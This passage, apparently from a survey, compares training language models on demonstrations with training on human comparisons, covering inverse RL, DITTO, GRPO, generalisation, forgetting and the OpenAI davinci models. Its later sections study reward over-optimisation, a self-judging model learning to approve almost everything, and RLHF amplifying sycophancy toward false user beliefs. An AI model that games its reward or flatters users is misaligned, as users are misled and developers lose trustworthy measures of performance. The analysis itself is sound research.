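Comparisons are not the only source of a reward. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, look for the reward that best explains a set of demonstrations. They assume that the model maximises this reward minus a KL penalty, and choose the reward that makes the demonstrations as probable as possible under the resulting policy. With $y$ for a demonstration and $\tilde{y}$ for a response from the model, they show that this is equivalent to solving

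$$\max_\phi \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,\tilde{y})}{\beta}\right] + D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Training alternates between two steps. One step trains the reward model to score demonstrations above the policy's responses, and the other trains the policy to raise the score of its responses without moving too far from the reference model. As in RLHF, the reward model's loss uses the difference between two scores, but this method assumes that the demonstration is better instead of relying on a human comparison.

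Suppose a model gives three responses equal probability and the only demonstration is of response C. SFT eventually gives C all the probability. If the reward can vary by at most $2\beta$, the inverse method raises C to 79 per cent and leaves each of the others at about 11 per cent. Leaving some probability on the other responses is useful if they were also acceptable, but a drawback if they were not.

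In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on only the preferred responses in Anthropic's comparison data. On new pairs, the SFT model gave the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. The models trained with an inferred reward favoured the preferred response, although their training data contained no rejected responses either.

Their larger test used a version that needs less computation and has no separate reward model. The policy itself implies the reward, as in DPO. This version raised the average score of Zephyr 7B, which had already been through SFT, from 59.48 to 61.03 on six benchmarks. SPIN, which Li and colleagues treat as a special case of their method, reached 61.02. Their version raised accuracy from 31.9 to 34.3 per cent in school mathematics but lowered it from 58.9 to 57.7 per cent on a broad test of knowledge.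 Most of these benchmarks have right and wrong answers, so they show little about whether people would prefer the new responses.

It isn't obvious why lowering the probability of the model's own responses helps. Swamy and colleagues proved that it has no effect on average with a linear loss and fresh samples. Their proof doesn't rule out a benefit in Li and colleagues' practical version, which uses a nonlinear loss and reuses samples for a while.

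In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) compared a reward model learned from demonstrations with one learned from comparisons. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the comparisons came from the same data. They trained small models, GPT-2 for harmlessness and Gemma 2B for helpfulness.

Sun and van der Schaar put the small model through SFT on GPT-4's answers, trained a classifier to distinguish the small model's answers before and after, and used the classifier's output as the reward. The more obvious classifier, which distinguishes GPT-4's answers from the small model's, can succeed by recognising phrases GPT-4 uses often, and a model trained on that reward might learn the phrases without becoming more helpful. Answers from two versions of the same model give the classifier fewer irrelevant differences to use. The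 before-and-after classifier worked best of the three versions they tried.

They tested each reward model by having the SFT model write several responses to each prompt and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. GPT-4 then judged the selected responses.

| First set of responses against second | Harmlessness: win, tie, lose | Helpfulness: win, tie, lose |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by reward from demonstrations, against ordinary SFT | 68%, 15%, 18% | 93%, 4%, 3% |
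| Selected by reward from comparisons, against ordinary SFT | 49%, 26%, 25% | 94%, 4%, 2% |
| Selected by reward from demonstrations, against reward from comparisons | 42%, 35%, 23% | 32%, 30%, 38% |

Either reward was far better than none, and neither was better on both tasks. This suggests that much of the benefit attributed to comparisons comes from having a reward to select responses with. However, GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, which may have favoured the reward based on demonstrations. Selection also requires generating several responses to each question. These results don't show whether training a policy on each reward would give the same ranking.

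### Learning one person's style from a few examples

Inverse reinforcement learning is especially useful when one person wants a model to write in a particular way and won't supply thousands of labels. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues developed DITTO for this purpose in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024). DITTO treats the person's few examples as better than anything the model has written, and the model's recent responses as better than its earlier ones.

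Training begins with a short round of SFT on the examples. The model then writes several responses to each example's prompt, and DPO trains it on pairs drawn from the assumed ranking. In each batch, 70 per cent of the pairs contain an example and a current response, 20 per cent contain an example and an older response, and 10 per cent contain a newer response and an older one. The updated model then writes new responses, and the process repeats. With four examples and ten responses to each, every round gives forty pairs of an example and a current response, with no extra work from the person.

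The assumption behind these pairs is reasonable for personal style, because a person's own emails are a good guide to how they want their emails to sound, but it would be riskier in mathematics, where the model's answer may be right and the person's wrong. The assumption that newer responses are better is only roughly true, since performance dipped slightly in the second round before improving.

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO with 16 people, many of them PhD students with experience prompting language models. Each person chose four email-writing tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback, and wrote two example emails for each of two tasks. They could start from a GPT-4 draft, and often changed nearly half of it. For the other two tasks, they compared emails from five methods without knowing which method produced each one.

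Every person made 20 comparisons, so each method took part in 128. The win rates below are averages over all four opponents.

| Method | Wins out of 128 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 88 | 68.8% |
| SFT on the same four examples | 71 | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt | 66 | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the person wrote and revised | 60 | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with no guidance on style | 35 | 27.3% |

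DITTO and SFT both started from Mistral 7B Instruct and learned from the same examples, so comparing them changes the training method but keeps the human data fixed. DITTO's lead was statistically significant, although the study was small. In a larger automatic test on the writing of 20 authors, with seven examples from each, GPT-4 judged which text sounded more like the author. DITTO had an average win rate of 77 per cent and SFT 65 per cent.

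The researchers also made a rough comparison between the two kinds of data. One of them wrote four demonstrations and compared 500 pairs of responses from Mistral. DPO on those comparisons never matched DITTO on the four demonstrations. The comparisons worked better when Mistral was trained with SFT on the demonstrations before producing the pairs, but 500 were still not enough to match DITTO. At the pace in *PERSONAJUDGE*, just under a minute per comparison, 500 would take about eight hours.

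Shaikh and colleagues attribute the failure to Mistral's samples, which were too unlike the person's writing for the choice between them to matter. This is the cold-start problem applied to one person's style. But the experiment had only one participant and 20 test pairs, so it can't establish how many comparisons a demonstration is worth.

DITTO still depends on earlier training with other people's data. When Shaikh and colleagues applied SFT to the base version of Mistral, which had not learned to follow instructions, the resulting model won only about 10 per cent of its comparisons with DITTO. They suspect that a few examples are not enough to teach a model both to follow instructions and to write like a particular person.

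### Copying successes or learning from failures too

A developer who has judgements of a model's responses can also train by imitation, running SFT on the best responses. Sun and van der Schaar did this using only the preferred responses from Anthropic's comparisons, and the model hardly improved. A preferred response is only the better of two, so it may still be poor.

Imitation has a better chance when its examples are selected more strictly. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) compared rejection fine-tuning with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), using the same prompts and the same automatic reward. Both methods trained on the model's own attempts. Rejection fine-tuning imitated only the successful ones, while GRPO also learned from the failures.

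The task was an artificial puzzle in which the researchers could check every step. The model had to reduce a string of letters to a single target letter using fixed rules. If "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". A model that goes straight from "bae" to "a" has taken a valid shortcut. The harder puzzles were too long to solve one rule at a time within the 256 tokens allowed, so the model needed shortcuts. But the reward checked only the format and the final letter, so a solution with an invalid step could still earn the reward.

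Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. GRPO kept improving and ended with its largest lead on the hardest puzzles. Before this training, the model had solved none of the 32 puzzles in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After GRPO, it could solve such puzzles within 16 attempts.

Both methods tried plenty of shortcuts, but most of those tried after rejection fine-tuning were invalid. The difference comes from what each method does with a bad step in a successful attempt. Suppose the model makes $G$ attempts at a puzzle and $n$ succeed, and a particular kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving aside the KL penalty and other details, GRPO makes that step more likely when

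$$\frac{k^+}{n} > \frac{k^-}{G-n},$$

and less likely when the inequality is reversed. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the 12 failures, its rates are 50 and 75 per cent. GRPO therefore discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning sees only the four successes and imitates the shortcut in two of them.

The same argument applies to human judgements. An answer can win a comparison even though it contains an invented detail. Training a model to imitate the winner teaches it to copy that detail, whereas training it on comparisons between winners and losers can discourage invented details if they appear more often in the losers.

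Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logical circuits. After GRPO training, it solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for the step-by-step method, with 16 attempts at each. The starting model rarely solved such circuits even with 1,024 attempts. This supports the finding that GRPO can build valid shortcuts. But this experiment compared GRPO with the starting model, so the evidence against rejection fine-tuning comes from the artificial puzzle.

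### How much to attribute to each change

The next table lists the contrasts that come closest to changing one thing at a time. The figures are on different scales, so their sizes are not directly comparable across studies.

| What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations from GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 | Win rate about 20 points higher |
| DPO on a small model's most confident 15% of comparisons instead of all of them | 36% accuracy instead of 32% |
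| Reward from GPT-4's demonstrations instead of comparisons | Harmlessness: 19.5 points more wins than losses; helpfulness: 6.5 points fewer |
| Comparisons used to repair demonstrations instead of for DPO | 38.5% accuracy in the best round instead of 35.9% |
| DITTO with new samples throughout training instead of only at the start | Win rate of 70.1% instead of 57.3% |
| Mistral 7B trained on pairs with its own responses instead of Llama 7B's | Win rate of 71.1% instead of 68.5% |
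| Llama 7B trained on pairs with its own responses instead of Mistral 7B's | Win rate of 45.0% instead of 47.6% |

Data quality has the most consistent effect. Sharma and colleagues attribute virtually all of the second stage's benefit to the gap between the model that wrote the demonstrations and the model that judged. Ye and colleagues found that discarding the less confident comparisons helped DPO more than switching to label refinement did, although label refinement also prioritized confident choices.

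In Sun and van der Schaar's experiments, learning a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons had no consistent effect. The demonstrations and comparisons also came from different sources, so even these experiments don't completely isolate the effect of the kind of data.

The contrast between DITTO and SFT shows that the training method matters even when the human data is fixed. Ye and colleagues tested whether label refinement did better than DPO only because it compares the model's answers with the original demonstrations. Giving DPO the same kind of pairs raised its best accuracy only from 35.9 to 36.3 per cent, so most of the gap comes from how the two methods use the comparisons in training.

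The evidence on whether on-policy training helps is mixed. Taking new samples throughout training added almost 13 points to DITTO's win rate, while Sharma and colleagues found no consistent advantage in training a model on its own responses. But the experiments tested different things. DITTO changes a model a lot with very few examples, so its early samples soon stop resembling what the model writes. Sharma and colleagues changed which model supplied the responses but did not collect new ones during training. One response in each of their standard pairs came from the model that wrote the demonstrations, so even pairs that included the trained model's own response were only half on-policy.

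## How each method changes generalisation, diversity and unwanted habits

Training on demonstrations and training on comparisons can both change how a model handles unfamiliar requests, how varied its answers are, whether it loses old abilities and whether it starts to flatter people. A win rate doesn't show these changes because it measures only which model's answers a judge prefers on one set of prompts.

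### Unfamiliar prompts

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested models from different stages of the standard pipeline, all built on Meta's LLaMA 7B. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the data from Stiennon and colleagues, and tested them on Reddit posts and news articles. For instruction following, they took existing SFT and RLHF models and tested them on three sets of prompts. The first set resembled the training prompts, and the second came from a mixture of other sources. The third contained requests with several connected steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing why it matters today.

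They also tested best-of-16, in which the SFT model generates sixteen responses and the reward model picks one. This uses the reward model without reinforcement learning, so it helps separate the effects of the two.

GPT-4 judged the responses against reference answers, and the SFT model came last on every set. Best-of-16 beat RLHF on summaries, and RLHF beat best-of-16 on instructions. But most of RLHF's lead over SFT on unfamiliar prompts was already there on familiar ones. When the test moved from Reddit to news, the scores of all three methods fell by about the same amount. Their scores also fell by similar amounts on the mixed instructions, although RLHF's results in direct comparisons with SFT improved by about 3.5 points. RLHF's score dropped much less than SFT's only on the requests with several steps.

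That last result is the best evidence here that RLHF generalises better, though response length may have contributed to it. RLHF models tend to write more, which could help when a request has several parts.

The news result also depends on the judge. Kirk and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts against human judgements on 25 articles, with two people judging each summary. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the references 24 per cent of the time and the SFT model's 8 per cent of the time, while people preferred each model's summaries to the references 30 per cent of the time. The sample is small, but people showed no sign of sharing GPT-4's preference for RLHF on news.

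Theory has not yet settled whether RLHF generalises better than SFT. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on RLHF's generalisation error that halves when the amount of data quadruples. The proof assumes a linear reward model, and the bound covers only RLHF, so it can't be used to compare the two methods.

### Variety in the answers

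To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They scored how much the summaries differed in wording and in meaning, and how often they contradicted one another. With LLaMA, RLHF greatly reduced the variety of wording and meaning but made no clear difference to contradictions. The paper gives exact figures for OPT, another family of Meta models. The table shows those for the 6.7-billion-parameter version, and higher scores mean more variety.

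| What the score compares | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of summaries of the same post | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Meaning of summaries of the same post | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Wording of summaries of different posts | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning of summaries of different posts | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The RLHF model wrote almost the same summary of a post every time, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as the SFT model's. Smaller OPT models did lose some variety across posts, and in the smallest, RLHF lowered the score for variety in meaning from 0.73 to 0.63. Best-of-16 caused little or no such loss, so the reward model alone doesn't explain the loss.

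Someone who wants one good summary may not mind getting the same one each time. The loss of diversity matters more when writing stories, suggesting ideas, or sampling many answers to keep the best.

Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalties from 0.01 to 1.0 and found that higher penalties reduced variety among summaries of the same post and generally made the summaries worse. In theory, a stronger penalty should preserve more of this variety. The formula for the ideal policy can't explain the result, so the cause may lie in how PPO searches for that policy.

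These results may not apply to longer answers. Early tests on the instruction-following models found no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because the measures suit short texts. Other training stages besides RLHF also affect variety. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of a model's next-token predictions and the variety of its complete outputs.

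A base model's probabilities often match how frequently its answers are right, but *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that RLHF can weaken this match by shifting probability towards the most likely answers.

### Does SFT only memorise?

The best-known claim about generalisation comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained a Llama model with 11 billion parameters on a card game and a navigation task, then tested it under different rules. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rules.

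| Task under the new rules | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures count correct individual steps. A program checked the answers and supplied the reward, so the experiment involved no human comparisons. Reinforcement learning also depended on an initial round of SFT, which taught the model a consistent output format.

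A fall from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent is too large to be explained only by SFT teaching the model little about navigation. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models were ignoring the new instructions. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained a model to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", then asked it to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead, and its success rate collapsed. When they gave it the same instruction but scored its answers by the old rule, success returned to about the level on the training task, because the model could still solve the puzzles but was still using the old words.

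The training prompts had always used the same four words for the directions, so training did not require the model to use that part of the prompt. Lin and colleagues fixed this by naming the directions with four random words in each training example. The model then did much better with names it had never seen, and no longer succeeded under the secret old rule.

On harder puzzles, with bigger grids or more boxes, SFT on answers alone still failed, but SFT on worked reasoning did much better. When the demonstrations had both varied prompts and worked reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning. However, the worked reasoning came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same task, so the SFT model was partly copying reasoning learned through reinforcement learning.

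Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a related objection about the amount of data in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct solution per problem did worse. But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem, so they made larger SFT datasets.

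| SFT dataset | Approximate size | Result on other kinds of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per problem | 15,000 | Clearly worse than reinforcement learning |
| As many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found | 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| As many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, including wrong ones | 138,000 | About the same |
| The same number, with 10 per cent from a stronger model | 138,000 | Better |

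Larger datasets also contained more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. Hou and colleagues used a language model to label the methods and found 138, most of them uncommon. As the dataset grew, these rarer methods solved more of the test questions.

On MMLU-Pro, a test that usually offers ten possible answers, the base model scored 9.2, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7, and a model trained by SFT on a stronger model's solutions scored 1.1. Guessing would score higher than 1.1, so the SFT model was probably failing to give answers in a format that could be scored. Some of what looks like general reasoning on such a test may therefore be the ability to format answers correctly.

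*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the experiments behind the slogan differed widely, for instance in training length and whether the demonstrations included extended reasoning. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that SFT's poor results may be due to unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit.

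These objections are convincing against the claim that imitation can only memorise, but they do less to show that human demonstrations are competitive. Generating the 138,000 solutions took only computing time. Paying people a dollar per solution would cost $138,000, and few people could supply eight different approaches to one problem. The lesson about prompts is easier to apply, because a developer whose annotators always work from the same template can vary it at little cost, whatever kind of data they are collecting.

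### Forgetting old abilities

Learning a new task can also damage a model's earlier abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, using both SFT and reinforcement learning with dozens of settings. They then retested it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning damaged earlier abilities less than SFT did, especially after training on mathematics.

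Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far each method moves the model. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the model gives the first 30 per cent of the time, the second 10 per cent of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards both correct answers equally tends to keep their three-to-one ratio, so the model ends up giving them 75 and 25 per cent of the time. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old is then $\ln(1/0.4) = 0.92$. If every demonstration gives the second answer, SFT trains the model to give only that answer, and the divergence is $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.30$. Both policies are always right, but SFT has moved further from the original model.

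They prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward finds the fully correct policy closest to the starting point. In their experiments, the divergence on the new task predicted the loss of old abilities well, accounting for 96 per cent of the variation in that loss in a small test with images of digits and 71 per cent in the language models.

To find out which part of reinforcement learning protects old abilities, they compared four methods on the science questions.

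| Source of the responses | Learns from correct responses only | Learns from wrong responses too |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | Imitating its own successes: less forgetting | GRPO: less forgetting |
| Elsewhere | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO, a relative of DPO: more forgetting |

The source of the responses mattered, but whether the method learned from wrong ones made little difference. SFT could also avoid the damage with suitable demonstrations. SFT on the output of a model already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same balance of new and old abilities as reinforcement learning itself. In the digit test, the researchers could calculate the ideal set of labels, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting.

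This suggests that human comparisons offer no special protection against losing old abilities when a developer uses ordinary DPO, since SimPO, like DPO, trains on fixed pairs of better and worse responses. PPO trains on the model's own responses, but InstructGPT still lost old abilities under it, especially before Ouyang and colleagues mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text.

The type of reward may explain the difference. A right-or-wrong reward stops changing the policy once every answer is right. A score fitted to human comparisons has no fixed maximum, so the policy can keep moving away from the original model as long as the score rises. Shenfeld and colleagues also used no KL penalty and didn't test rewards learned from people, so their theorem doesn't cover ordinary RLHF.

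### Changing one thing at a time

If comparisons give finer control, a developer should be able to use them to change one aspect of a model's behaviour without affecting the rest. A single overall preference is poorly suited to this because it combines judgements of accuracy, length and tone. One solution is to train a separate reward model for each fault.

Wu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Annotators marked the faults in long answers to factual questions. One reward model scored phrases for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, another scored sentences for factual errors, and a third scored whole answers for missing information. The policy trained on a weighted sum of the three scores. Giving more weight to relevance made the answers shorter, and giving it less made them longer. The developer could therefore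 adjust the behaviour by retraining with new weights, without collecting new labels. However, improving one score can worsen another, because a longer answer leaves out less but has more room for irrelevant material.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, use a checklist for each prompt. If someone asks for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel", a response that meets two of those requirements gets a reward of two thirds. Training on these rewards improved results on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, by up to 11.1 points. A language model wrote the checklists and judged the responses, so the experiment did not test whether people would score each requirement reliably. The crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, which is some reason to think people would.

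Dash and colleagues also show why splitting a judgement into separate requirements can help. If the judge's errors on different requirements are independent, averaging four verdicts cuts the largest possible variance to a quarter of that for a single verdict. But partial credit can reward failure, because a response that meets three of the four requirements scores 0.75 even if the user needed all four.

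Demonstrations can control individual attributes too, as they did for the layout of mathematics answers, the tone of one person's emails and the use of "I don't know". Rewards had a clearer advantage in reducing factual errors in long answers, such as the biographies in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

The claim of finer control is too broad. Demonstrations work well when someone can show the desired length, layout or tone. Separate scores are more useful when only part of an answer is faulty, or when the developer wants to try different balances between competing aims.

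### When a higher score means worse answers

Training searches for responses that score well, and some score well only because the reward model overrates them. As training continues, these responses can come to dominate, which is how reward over-optimisation develops.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model to label pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the small models and checked the results with the large one. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

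They found that two simple curves described the large model's score. Let $d$ be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and let $a$ and $b$ be constants fitted to the results. Then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

The term with $a$ represents the early improvement, and the term with $b$ represents the growing harm from the reward model's errors. For best-of-$n$, the score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, while for reinforcement learning it does so at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A developer can't work out $a$ and $b$ from the training score, so finding the peak requires fresh judgements of the policy's output during training.

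Dash and colleagues found a more extreme case when one model both wrote and judged the responses. Its measured reward improved, but by step 400 its IFEval score had fallen from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent. The model was learning to approve almost everything. They reduced the problem by continuing to train the judge on examples with known answers and by penalising blanket approval. An ordinary reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so the policy can exploit its existing errors but cannot make it more lenient.

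### From a slight preference to a habit

A reward that captures people's preferences exactly can still be harmful. For example, it can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's view when that view is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces how a small bias in comparisons can grow into a strong tendency to agree.

Suppose a user states a false belief. The reference model agrees 20 per cent of the time and corrects the user otherwise. When annotators compare the two kinds of answer, they choose the agreeable one 55 per cent of the time, perhaps because it sounds kinder or because some of them share the belief. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreement scores $\ln(55/45) = 0.20$ more than correction. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of agreement by $e^{0.20/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL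 penalty.

| How often annotators choose the agreeable answer | Agreement with $\beta = 1$ | Agreement with $\beta = 0.1$ | Agreement with $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 17% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 23% | 65% | 93% |

Kirk and colleagues used a penalty of 0.05, so these values are plausible. However, real training may stop well short of the ideal policy, and the effect also depends on the scale of the scores. The first row shows that the same mechanism can almost eliminate sycophancy if annotators lean slightly against it.

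Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that, for any behaviour, such as agreeing or using bullet points, the change in how often it occurs is proportional to its covariance with $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model. Training makes a behaviour more common if responses with that behaviour tend to have higher values of $e^{r/\beta}$. A model that almost never agrees with the false belief before training changes little unless the penalty is very weak, because it produces few agreeable responses to reinforce.

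With a strong penalty, whether training increases or reduces sycophancy depends on the average log-odds of people's choices, which can favour a different answer from the majority of their votes. Suppose the agreeable answer wins 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the user's belief is dangerous. It wins 54 per cent of the time overall, but its average log-odds are $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 = -0.09$, so training would reduce sycophancy slightly. With a weak penalty, a few agreeable answers with very high scores can make training increase sycophancy instead.

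Shapira and colleagues measured how common the bias is by adding a user's mistaken suggestion to questions with known answers. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

They then used the same scores to predict how selection would affect sycophancy. When a reward model chose the best of several answers from an SFT model, sycophancy increased with the number of answers on prompts where agreement scored higher, and decreased on the others. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT version. These results support the account of how optimisation magnifies a bias in the reward. They are weaker evidence about where the bias came from,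 because the researchers did not train reward models on comparisons with different amounts of human bias.

They suspect that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because that person is more likely to share the prompt's mistaken belief. They have not tested this, but a developer could do so by having different annotators judge the answers to some prompts. They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example with a 55 per cent preference, a penalty of 0.20 would return the rate of agreement to 20 per cent. Such answers are hard to detect reliably, especially when a user only implies a belief or a response avoids taking a position.

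Length bias can grow in the same way. Suppose the lengths of the SFT model's summaries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten words. If each extra word adds only 0.01 to the score, people choose a summary that is ten words longer 52.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The ideal policy's average length rises by the variance times the score per word, divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.05$, that is $100 \times 0.01 / 0.05 = 20$ words. Reward models can also add their own bias. Stiennon and colleagues found that theirs was more biased towards longer summaries than people were.

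SFT has no comparable way to magnify a fault, since a model that imitates perfectly repeats the fault only as often as the demonstrations do. But SFT depends heavily on the quality of its demonstrations, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*. It can also copy accidental features of the demonstrations, such as the fixed direction words in Sokoban.

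Faults are easier to find in demonstrations than in comparisons. An editor can read a demonstration that agrees with a false belief and remove it. If people comparing answers favour agreement 55 per cent of the time, each choice may look reasonable, and the bias becomes visible only when someone counts hundreds of them.

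## What released models and published training recipes show

In 2022 OpenAI offered customers two models from the GPT-3 family that seem to allow a direct comparison of the two approaches. It trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 by PPO against a reward model, and customers could ask both the same question. People drew strong conclusions from the two models, but some of those conclusions relied on a mistake about how OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002.

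### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, the supervised model learned from both written demonstrations and highly rated samples from models. OpenAI called this method FeedME, and readers of OpenAI's model index reported that a sample qualified only if a labeller gave it seven out of seven. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with standard RLHF.

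OpenAI therefore used human judgements to train both models. For text-davinci-002, it used them to select responses for the model to imitate, as in rejection fine-tuning, and for text-davinci-003, it used them as the source of a reward. Any difference between the two models is better evidence about how to train on judgements than about whether to buy judgements or demonstrations.

For most of 2022, many people believed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. A pseudonymous researcher, janus, wrote a widely read post about the narrow range of its responses, called "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF, and janus removed "RLHF" from the title and explained the error in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. By then janus had discussed the model's oddities with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected to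 the claim that it was trained with RLHF.

The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI's announcement of January 2022 described RLHF with PPO and stated that the resulting models were now the defaults in its API. Only a footnote added that the deployed versions used the same human data with a "similar but slightly different training method". No reader could have worked out from this that the deployed models had skipped reinforcement learning. A later forum post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, accuses the company of lying about its research. A reply disputes that OpenAI explicitly lied but grants that anyone who did not read the documentation very carefully could get the wrong idea.

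The correction removes one piece of evidence against RLHF, but other evidence remains. Kirk and colleagues measured a large loss of variety after RLHF in a controlled experiment, and janus still thought RLHF could cause mode collapse too.

The correction also does not show that imitating people narrows a model. Jan Leike, who led the team at OpenAI, said the highly rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have copied their narrowness.

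Selecting only top-rated samples can also reduce variety, even when no RLHF model is involved. Suppose a model writes in three styles, 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time, and labellers give full marks to 40 per cent of responses in the first style and 10 per cent in the others. The first style then makes up 80 per cent of the top-rated responses. If a model learns to imitate those responses and labellers rate its new ones the same way, the first style's share of the top-rated responses rises to 94 per cent.

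### Whether supervised training could have produced ChatGPT

The two models came up again in early 2023, in a long exchange under Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to early 2021, defended that work against the charge that it had sped up AI by making it more profitable. He argued in part that RLHF did not yet matter much commercially, because imitation learning worked nearly as well.

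Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this very hard to reconcile with the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched two months earlier. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT's effect on AI research was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment.

Christiano replied that the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 was real but modest, judging by head-to-head comparisons he had seen. He put more weight on OpenAI having trained ChatGPT to converse directly with users, whereas earlier models were meant for developers, and having made it much easier to try. He also said that people had not noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3. He thought supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

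ChatGPT's popularity can't settle this. Habryka pointed to an estimate by the bank UBS that it had reached 100 million monthly users by January, but a free and convenient chat window could explain much of that. Individual impressions also differed. One commenter, who had been unimpressed by text-davinci-002 in several small Turing tests, found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. Another found ChatGPT about as good as text-davinci-003 and more annoying.

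The comparison between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 is cleaner because both models answered through the same API, but it still has confounds. Participants in the thread noted that 003 might have had different pre-training data, or an extra round of some other training that improves a base model. Its PPO stage also followed supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and possibly FeedME. If so, 003 received all the training 002 did and more, which is the same problem as in the InstructGPT experiments.

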